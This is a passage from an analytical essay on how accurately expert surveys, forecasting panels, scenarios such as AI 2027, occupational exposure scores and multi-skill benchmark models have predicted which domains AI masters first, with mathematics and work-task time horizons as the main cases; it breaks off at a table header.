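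The table also shows the other 20 milestones as they stood in February 2023, although AI has surely reached some of them since. It can probably now write a good school essay, translate like a fluent amateur and read aloud like a voice actor. If those three are counted as reached, the concordance on Levermore's dates is 0.51, but it would be 0.63 if AI had reached neither mathematics milestone. Two badly placed milestones out of 32 therefore remove nearly all the apparent skill. The experts had some idea of the order among everyday language and game tasks, but they wrongly put mathematics near the end.

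### What did researchers expect in 2023 and 2024?

One could excuse the 2016 respondents because modern language models didn't exist yet. The 2023 survey took place after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it asked about 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues state in one sentence that respondents expected all but four to be feasible within ten years, but they then list six exceptions. Those six, with laundry for comparison, were:

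| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Less than 10 |
| Replicating a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Installing the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | 27 |

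AI solved the last of these in about three years instead of the expected 27, about nine times as fast. If the respondents had been wrong only about pace, the other milestones would also have come about nine times as fast. House wiring would have become feasible in 2025 and laundry about a year after the survey. But in February 2026 robots still struggled to connect cables, even in the laboratory, and were much slower than people. No single correction to the pace can explain both the mathematics and the wiring, so the respondents also got the order wrong.

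The seven tasks compared here are not a fair sample of the 39 in the 2023 survey, so they can't show how accurate the survey was overall. Respondents also expected that within five years AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch and write songs that pass for a famous musician's. These forecasts, which placed some programming and creative work early, look much better than the one for mathematics.

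A year later, researchers still expected mathematics to come late. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for solving a problem of the Millennium type was about 2054, 30 years away (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's announcement about Navier-Stokes came 21 months after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

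The forecast for mathematics also fits badly with the same survey's overall forecast. Respondents gave even odds that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, 12 years before they expected it to solve such a problem. Both dates could be right, because a machine could outperform every mathematician and still fail at a problem that nobody has solved. But between 2023 and 2024, the date for all tasks moved five years earlier, while the date for the mathematics problem moved about four years later.

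Similarly, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to revise their view of AI as a whole without working out what this implies for particular tasks.

The 2023 survey also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last for AI to automate fully. The most common group was "computer and mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by 77 for the natural and social sciences and 56 for healthcare practitioners. This may partly reflect a bias towards their own work, since most respondents were computer scientists and the survey had just asked them when AI could automate the job of AI researcher. Their answer isn't refuted yet, because AI can solve famous mathematics problems without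 being able to do everything in a mathematician's job. But it fits poorly with their expectation that AI would soon write whole websites.

Respondents may have put mathematics so late because they judged difficulty for AI by difficulty for people, though the papers don't collect reasons. In 2016, the milestones they placed last were proving new theorems, matching the best Putnam students and writing a bestselling novel, which very few people can do. They expected AI to fold laundry in under six years and handle telephone banking in about eight, which most people could learn. Games are an exception, because respondents expected AI to beat the world's best poker and StarCraft players within about six years. AI had already beaten human champions at chess and Go by 2016, so respondents had evidence against this intuition for games but not for mathematics research.

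The surveys may also have missed the people who knew most. AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses for the 2024 round, and about 10% of those contacted replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where the survey finds its names.

### Did selected panels do better?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, chooses its forecasters more carefully, recruiting both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament about risks to humanity, with rewards for accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups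 were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on MATH (contest problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). It also reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. These results show that forecasters misjudged the pace of progress, but we still don't know whether they misjudged which test models would do well on first.

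The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has asked 339 experts for forecasts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years before 2030.

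LEAP also asked whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is easier than solving one alone. Its experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of doing either by 2040 and, as AIgazine reports, a 20% chance by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

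These forecasts were much better than the one from the December 2024 survey, though the question was also easier. The panel got the order right within mathematics, expecting high FrontierMath scores before a solution to a Millennium problem. But it expected these events to be years apart, and both had happened by the end of September 2026.

LEAP's forecasters made much smaller errors in other areas. Todd reports that most expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Progress came years earlier than forecast in mathematics, months earlier in software and roughly on time in the wider economy. These uneven errors are partly errors about order, because forecasters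 misjudged the gap in timing between mathematics and the other areas.

Forecasts for a single year ahead were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Three of its benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | – | 62% | 82% |
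| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters ranked all three tests in the right order, although their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Their ranking of OSWorld above FrontierMath is impressive because current scores gave little basis for it. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised FrontierMath's score from 2% to 24% and left the two tests almost tied. Forecasters correctly expected OSWorld, which tests computer use, to pull ahead over the next year.

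But the good forecast for FrontierMath depended on the o3 announcement. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before it gave a median for the end of 2025 that AI had already passed by the end of 2024. Respondents hadn't predicted the jump, though they revised their forecasts quickly once they saw it. A year later the order changed again, as scores on FrontierMath rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months.

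### Did those who expected fast progress expect mathematics to lead?

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, is a useful test case because he expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel and published his own errors. He predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October that seemed on track. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His forecasts had roughly the right pace for long software tasks but were years too late for mathematics.

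His forecasts for competitive programming were also too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult contest problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Contests and mathematics surprised him most. Answers in both are easy to check, though that may not be the whole explanation.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes with mathematics. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. He also read low scores too pessimistically, and says that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

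Many benchmark forecasts use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first. Suppose a model starts at 2% on a test and steady progress doubles its odds of success every six months. After six months it scores about 4%. If it kept gaining two points every six months, it would reach about 14% after three years, but the curve gives 57%. A straight-line forecast therefore makes success look much further off than it is on tests where models score close to zero, as they did on FrontierMath in 2024.

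Other people who expected rapid progress pointed mainly to programming. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Actual progress was only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days. The arguments overestimated the pace of progress in programming in 2025, the year before mathematics began to advance much faster than almost anyone expected.

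A few people did foresee the advances in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted them in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". One successful prediction from a well-known optimist is weak evidence of skill, especially since many people were making bold predictions at the time, but it does show that someone could imagine the order a year in advance.

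The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes AI companies using AI to speed up their own research, with dramatic consequences by 2027. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. Some parts, such as revenue growth, arrived early. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

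The speed-up of AI research also came early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues combined METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before with METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI's effect on AI research is therefore five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the lead could be larger or smaller. Still, if the scenario was too fast overall but too slow on AI research and revenue, some of its parts must have come in a different order from the one it described.

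These comparisons measure the scenario's pace, and none covers mathematics. But *AI 2027* boldly predicted that AI would transform AI research before most other kinds of work. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey leaned the other way. They put AI-written machine learning papers 19 years away and most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated. So far the evidence favours the scenario, because AI is already speeding up AI research while overall employment has barely changed.

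Making researchers faster is easier than replacing them, though, and agents still did badly when they did open-ended research alone. Lifland and his coauthors now all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. If they are right, AI research will be one of the first jobs that AI can fully take over.

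## Have forecasts for occupations and real work pointed to the right places?

In surveys, experts estimate when AI will reach a milestone. Economists have also scored whole occupations by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, which they call exposure. These scores measure only what AI could do, though people often read them as forecasts of where AI will arrive first. How much workers use AI also depends on prices, rules and habits, and what happens to their jobs depends on customers and employers as well. For example, a lawyer might be able to give AI half of her work but give it only a tenth, and she might keep her job in either case.

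### How exposure scores work

The best-known early scores come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgments to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The model used nine job characteristics that represent three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

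Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from what AI was already getting better at. They listed ten applications, such as image recognition and translation, and asked people how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities. An occupation's exposure is then

exposure = Σ AⱼLⱼIⱼ / Σ LⱼIⱼ,

where Aⱼ is how strongly AI relates to ability j, Lⱼ is the level of that ability the job requires and Iⱼ is its importance to the job. Office jobs score high and physical ones low.

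Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks. If many patents mention diagnosing diseases, occupations that involve diagnosing diseases get a higher exposure score. The score measures what inventors are working on, so it comes closest to the explanation that developers' effort decides what advances first. The method rated clinical laboratory technicians and chemical engineers as highly exposed.

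Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the first widely used scores for language models. People and GPT-4 labelled each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks that a model could speed up by itself count fully, and tasks that would need extra software built around the model count half:

exposure = (direct tasks + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks.

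An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six are direct and eight need extra software, would have an exposure of 50%.

None of the last three methods gives dates. A forecaster can get an order of advance from them only by assuming that AI will reach the more exposed occupations sooner. A task that takes half as long with AI may still need a person for the remaining time.

### Three occupations compared

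The scores disagree sharply about some jobs:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Later scores | What AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 4% | High | 25% to 79% of OpenAI's research tasks, depending on the kind |
| Lawyer | 4% | High | About half of written legal tasks |
| Short-order cook | 94% | Low or zero | No robot had attempted a complete recipe by February 2026 |

Frey and Osborne's scores got these three occupations roughly backwards. They were right that handling objects is difficult for machines, but they still gave the cook a high probability of automation, and writing code is much less protected than they thought. Their forecast covers every kind of machine and runs until about 2033, so they could still be partly right if kitchen robots take over cooking. But the order is already wrong, because AI does a large share of programming and almost no cooking.

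The later scores look much better, but they were easier to get right. By 2023, language models could already write code and draft contracts, so Eloundou and colleagues were partly describing capabilities that already existed. Three chosen occupations also can't show how accurate any method is overall.

### Do people use AI where the scores said they would?

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to work activities. They scored each occupation by how often people used AI for its activities, how successful that use was and how much of each activity AI could cover. These scores correlated with the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues at 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across broad occupational groups. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 2023 scores put about 76% of pairs of occupations, and about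 86% of pairs of groups, in the same order as the Copilot scores.

That is far better than the AI Impacts surveys did with milestones. But many of these pairs are easy, such as a translator and a roofer. Both methods also use language models to label tasks from the same catalogue, so they may share mistakes.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, made a similar comparison in *Labor market impacts of AI*, using conversations with Claude. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks for which people used Claude as feasible. They had also rated 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs as feasible, but Claude covered only 33% of the tasks in those jobs. A score that rates nearly all screen work as feasible will include most of what people do with AI, but it can't show which tasks they will hand over first.

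AI use can also spread at different speeds within one company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* compares the company's own departments between November 2025 and June 2026. Median use of Codex, its coding agent, grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. Lawyers and recruiters moved to the agent later than others but then switched faster. A department that barely used AI in November could grow quickly from a low base, but the differences still show that use at any one time partly reflects who started early.

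Employment data are an even less direct test of what AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. These findings can both be true if companies hire fewer beginners and keep their existing staff. Neither finding shows whether AI performs best in the most exposed occupations.

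### Does AI do best in the most exposed jobs?

AI's performance seems at first to contradict the exposure scores. In the MIT FutureTech study, experienced workers rated AI's answers to tasks from 22 job families. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate and installation and repair tasks had the highest, but exposure scores are higher for legal work than for installation and repair.

Exposure scores, though, mostly count how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could plausibly help with, while Mertens and colleagues measured how often models succeeded at only those kinds of tasks. Suppose a model could attempt 90% of legal tasks and 20% of repair tasks. At the study's success rates of 50% for legal tasks and 69% for repair tasks, it would complete 45% of all the legal tasks and 14% of all the repair tasks. Lawyers would be more exposed even though the model is worse at the legal tasks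 it attempts. A forecaster needs both the share of tasks a model can attempt and its success rate on them, and exposure scores provide only the share.

Two other benchmarks use real work products. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* from tasks in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared AI and expert results without knowing which were which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rated its result as good as or better than the expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. Models did well at software development and poorly at film editing and audio work.

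The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different picture in the same autumn. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of them. Agents have become much stronger since then, so that figure is out of date.

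Most of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% probably comes from differences in task design. GDPval's tasks take a person about seven hours on average and come with precise instructions, while the freelance projects are longer and often require video, three-dimensional models or several files that have to fit together. The few successes on the freelance projects were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and data visualisation. Audio editing and image creation involve the creative work that Frey and Osborne expected to hold machines back. Exposure scores for language models predicted the reports and charts better, but a score for a whole occupation is little help in predicting which file formats an agent will fail to handle.

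Success rates can vary more within one occupation than between occupations. The gap between the best and worst job families in the MIT study was 19 percentage points. Within AI research at OpenAI, the gap between tasks was 54 points, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which models train or take tests. The studies measure success differently, so the two gaps are only loosely comparable. Still, a single score for "software developer" would not show this variation between tasks.

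### What do AI companies' own records show?

OpenAI has published two reports on how well agents do the tasks that its researchers actually give them. For the first, published on 6 September 2026, an AI classifier reviewed records of past sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. However, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

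The success rates in the second report, from November, count only work that agents finished without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the report also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from researchers choosing tasks better, not from better agents.

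Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compares these figures with the time horizons that the ECI implies, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon. The implied horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons at work. By the same standard, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more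 than 100 times too long.

The implied horizons are uncertain. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as Naam shows it, is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Any longer estimate assumes that the old relationship between the ECI and time horizons still holds. If we compare OpenAI's 16 minutes with four hours, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to 15-fold.

### Why are horizons so much shorter at work?

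One reason is that METR and the companies probably mean different things by an hour of work. METR timed skilled professionals who were new to the project, and it acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* also notes that someone who knows the code can skip the hours a newcomer spends reading it. Naam accepts that familiarity could make a tenfold difference. If it does, and OpenAI's times describe people who know the project, the 33-fold gap falls to about threefold and Google's to about fourfold.

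Requests at work can also be ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools can break. Such failures shorten an agent's time horizon more when the required success rate is high. Suppose 15% of requests fail however good the agent is. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. With the usual slope of METR's curve (β = 0.6), this makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long, but the 50% horizon about two-thirds as long. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for such failures, so they can't be counted again to explain the whole gap. The right size for that adjustment is uncertain, although he says his conclusions don't depend on it.

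Requiring a higher success rate also shortens horizons on benchmarks. With the same slope, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours and a 90% horizon of 47 minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues from METR's data that demanding more reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. A horizon reported without its success rate is therefore of little use for judging whether an employer could rely on the agent.

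Real tasks are also messier. METR rated its original tasks for features that make them more like hard real-world work, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result. This is a fair criticism of using the headline horizon to measure what AI can do at work. But METR also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks, so the gap between them wasn't growing.

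Low reliability doesn't make agents useless. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, and it takes 45 minutes to write the request and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task herself. Her expected time is

0.75 + (1 − s) × 4 hours,

where s is the agent's chance of success. At 79%, she saves almost two and a half hours on average, and at 25% she saves 15 minutes. Delegating is worthwhile once s exceeds 19%, provided that she can recognise a failure. That proviso matters, because TechRadar reports that work which seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

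This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail so often. In a survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The time agents spent working for each researcher also grew 11-fold between May and October, much faster than the agents' success rates. Measured use can therefore rise steeply in a field where AI still fails at most of the longer tasks.

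### Is the gap growing?

If horizons at work double as often as those on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings. At one doubling every 130 days, the rate the ECI trend implies, real work at OpenAI would be 22 months behind benchmarks. If unfamiliarity accounts for a factor of ten in that gap, the remaining delay would be seven months. Such a delay would change the dates in a forecast, but it would change the order in which AI masters different kinds of work only if some kinds are further behind than others.

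Naam claims that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, by the five-point rule, time horizons should have grown 3.8-fold in the seven months from March to October.

Whether aggregate progress carried over to this work depends on the assumed curve. If the slope stayed at 0.6, the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies 3.4-fold growth, and the rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks implies 4.4-fold growth. That is almost exactly what the index predicted. The earlier conversion of these rates into time horizons, which let the slope change, gave 2.6-fold growth at 50% reliability and only 1.3-fold at 80%. Aggregate progress therefore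 carried over to tasks of two to eight hours, but much less to the short tasks that an agent should almost always get right.

A change in what researchers ask for could produce that pattern. If the share of impossible requests rose from 10% to 15% while the agents' true horizon grew 3.8-fold, the measured 80% horizon would grow only 1.7-fold. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer, higher-level work, which makes such a shift plausible, but it hasn't published the share of impossible requests. Agents may also have a rate of careless errors that more capability doesn't remove, in which case Naam would be right about reliable work even if the 50% trend continues.

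I think there is strong evidence of a gap in level but weak evidence that it is growing. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by saving a set of old requests, running each new model on that same set, and separating the results by kind of task.

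## Which methods forecast progress domain by domain, and how well have they been tested?

Expert panels and exposure scores depend on people's judgment of what AI will be able to do. Researchers can also use models' test results to calculate which domains will advance first. They can estimate several skills at once, match a task's demands to a model's abilities, or extend a separate trend for each domain. Each approach allows one domain to overtake another, which the single scale behind Epoch AI's index rules out.

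### Fitting several skills at once

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, first added groups of people to Epoch AI's scale to compare models with, for example, experts in a subject. This failed for some tests because a single scale can't place people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people score near 100% on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite.

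In September 2026, the lab published a version with four skills. It uses the benchmark scores of AI models and of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The formula is

expected score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities of the person or model, a₁ to a₄ are how much each ability affects the benchmark score, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing.

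Suppose a four-option exam has a difficulty of 4 and depends on two skills, each with a weight of 1. A model with an ability of 3 in one skill and 1 in the other should score 62.5%, whichever skill is stronger. A model with abilities of 5 and 0 should score 80%, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. That is doubtful for much real work, where an agent that writes well but can't open the right file still fails. The lab tried a version in which a test requires every skill at once, but the fitting procedure didn't converge.

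Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. With so little data, repeated runs of the basic model found two different sets of skills. The lab therefore added two assumptions:

1. Experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members.
2. Each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before it, and more so after a longer gap. The data can overrule this assumption.

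With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills. The lab then took the record-setting models on each skill, measured their trend over 18 months and extended it until it passed each group of people:

| Skill | Typical tests | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | AI is already above every human group |
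| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Skilled generalists around September 2026, committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | None, because the data include no frontier models |

### How far can the four-skill forecasts be trusted?

The lab estimated how well the model would predict each score without having seen it. The measure adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the true scores, so higher is better. The model with four skills scored about 1,000 points higher than the model with one, with a standard error of 33. The two assumptions contributed about 107 of those points, so most of the improvement came from the extra skills.

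This is good evidence that one skill is too few, but it doesn't test forecasting. A model that fills in a missing 2025 score can use results from 2026, which nobody had in 2025. Some of the improvement may come from fitting people's scores better, which wouldn't help predict AI. The lab hasn't yet backtested its forecasts, but lists this as future work.

The dates also depend on where the model places the human groups. Four of the ten runs fitted the scores equally well but placed the groups differently, which shifted the dates by months to years. In those four runs, AI will soon pass every human group on agentic capabilities but is still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

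The forecast order is therefore only partly settled. Science comes first in every run, although the lab thinks this mainly reflects how widely models can recall facts. Experts with doctorates scored 43% on the hazardous chemistry questions, and the best model scored 81%. Agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence reach expert standard at similar times in the main runs, but agentic capabilities get there clearly earlier in the other four. The human levels for agentic work are based on a handful of measurements. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games suggests that the fluid intelligence dates may be too late, though extra software contributed to that score.

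### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

The skills in a fitted model can change whenever researchers add new models or tests, which is also the ADeLe Team's objection to factor analysis. The team's own method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), defines the abilities beforehand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe its 18 dimensions:

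| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, identifying relevant information, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences |
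| Other sources of difficulty | How unusual the task is, how much work it takes |

*Scales++* (2025) uses the 16 dimensions in the first two rows to choose smaller sets of questions, so that testing a model costs less.

ADeLe works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates how much each question demands on every dimension, from 0 to 5, by following written descriptions of the levels. For knowledge of a science, level 3 is high school, level 4 is undergraduate study and level 5 is graduate study.
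2. The AI model being tested answers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. The researchers estimate its ability on each dimension. This is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher.
4. A separate statistical program learns how the ratings relate to that model's successes and failures. It can then predict the chance of success on any new question that GPT-4o has rated.

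GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample of questions. The profiles also help explain why a model scores differently on tests with the same label. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, demands only 2 and 1 respectively, and the model scores 90.5%. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands around 4 or 5, and the model scores 13.3%.

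Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models. They used a form of concordance, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. It was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. Predictions based only on a model's average score can't do better than 0.5, because they give every question the same probability. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did about as well on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

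### Do predictions for new tasks extend to new models?

Zhou and colleagues showed that ADeLe can predict how a known model will do on unfamiliar work, but they didn't test whether it can predict how a future model will do. They withheld tasks and benchmarks from the program, which always learned from the same model's other answers. A future model has no answers to learn from, so a forecaster must first predict its abilities.

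If every ability rose at a known rate and a task required all of them, the slowest would set the date:

t = the largest value of (dₖ − cₖ) / rₖ,

where dₖ is the task's demand on ability k, cₖ is AI's current level and rₖ is the number of levels it gains a year. Suppose AI is at level 3 in both reasoning and knowledge, and gains 1 level a year in reasoning and 0.4 in knowledge. A task that demands 4.5 in reasoning and 3 in knowledge is 1.5 years away. A task that demands 3.5 and 4 is 2.5 years away, although the average demand is the same.

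The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab plotted the ADeLe abilities of 21 models against their release dates and found roughly straight upward trends in nearly all of ten groups of dimensions. Extending these trends is risky because ADeLe has no questions rated above 5, and the best models have passed that level in every group. Their abilities are therefore estimated from questions that are mostly too easy for them. The data also exclude Claude models, images and tool use.

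New training methods can also change which abilities improve fastest. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason improved mathematics, logic and the understanding of other minds. A forecaster who extended each trend before reasoning models arrived would have missed that change. To test the program properly, researchers would need to train it only on models released before some date and have it predict the answers of later ones.

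### Cognitive profiles for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applied a similar idea to jobs. The researchers chose 18 abilities that matter at work, such as planning, working memory and empathy, and had two language models rate how much each of nearly 20,000 test questions demands them. They dropped two abilities because the models' ratings disagreed too much, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demand one ability often demand several others.

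The researchers then asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each employee picked five important activities and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. An AI system's suitability for an activity is

suitability = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₙ^wₙ,

where each θ is the system's level on an ability and each w is that ability's share of the points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of six Google and OpenAI systems for all 18 activities. All six systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. Employees described most activities as needing a similar mix of planning, memory and language, so the scores distinguish between systems better than between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged only from 4.1 to 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, which is too narrow to show much about which activity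 AI will master first.

The method also measures how important an ability is to a job, but not how much of it the job requires. Language may be the most important ability for both a receptionist and a treaty negotiator, but the negotiator needs far more of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the scores as a way to compare systems before a trial, not as probabilities of success.

In a test on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly about 90% of the time. But the answers were simulated with the same assumptions used to analyze them, so the test shows that the calculation works if those assumptions are true. Only results from real workplaces could show whether they are.

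### A separate trend for each domain

A forecaster can also measure the time horizon in each domain and extend each trend separately. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, does this for seven domains from METR's 2025 comparison. The last two columns below show how long AI would take to reach two standards if each domain's horizon kept doubling at its past rate. The longer standard, about 730 hours, is where the paper's projections stop.

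| Domain | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Years to 8 hours | Years to 730 hours |
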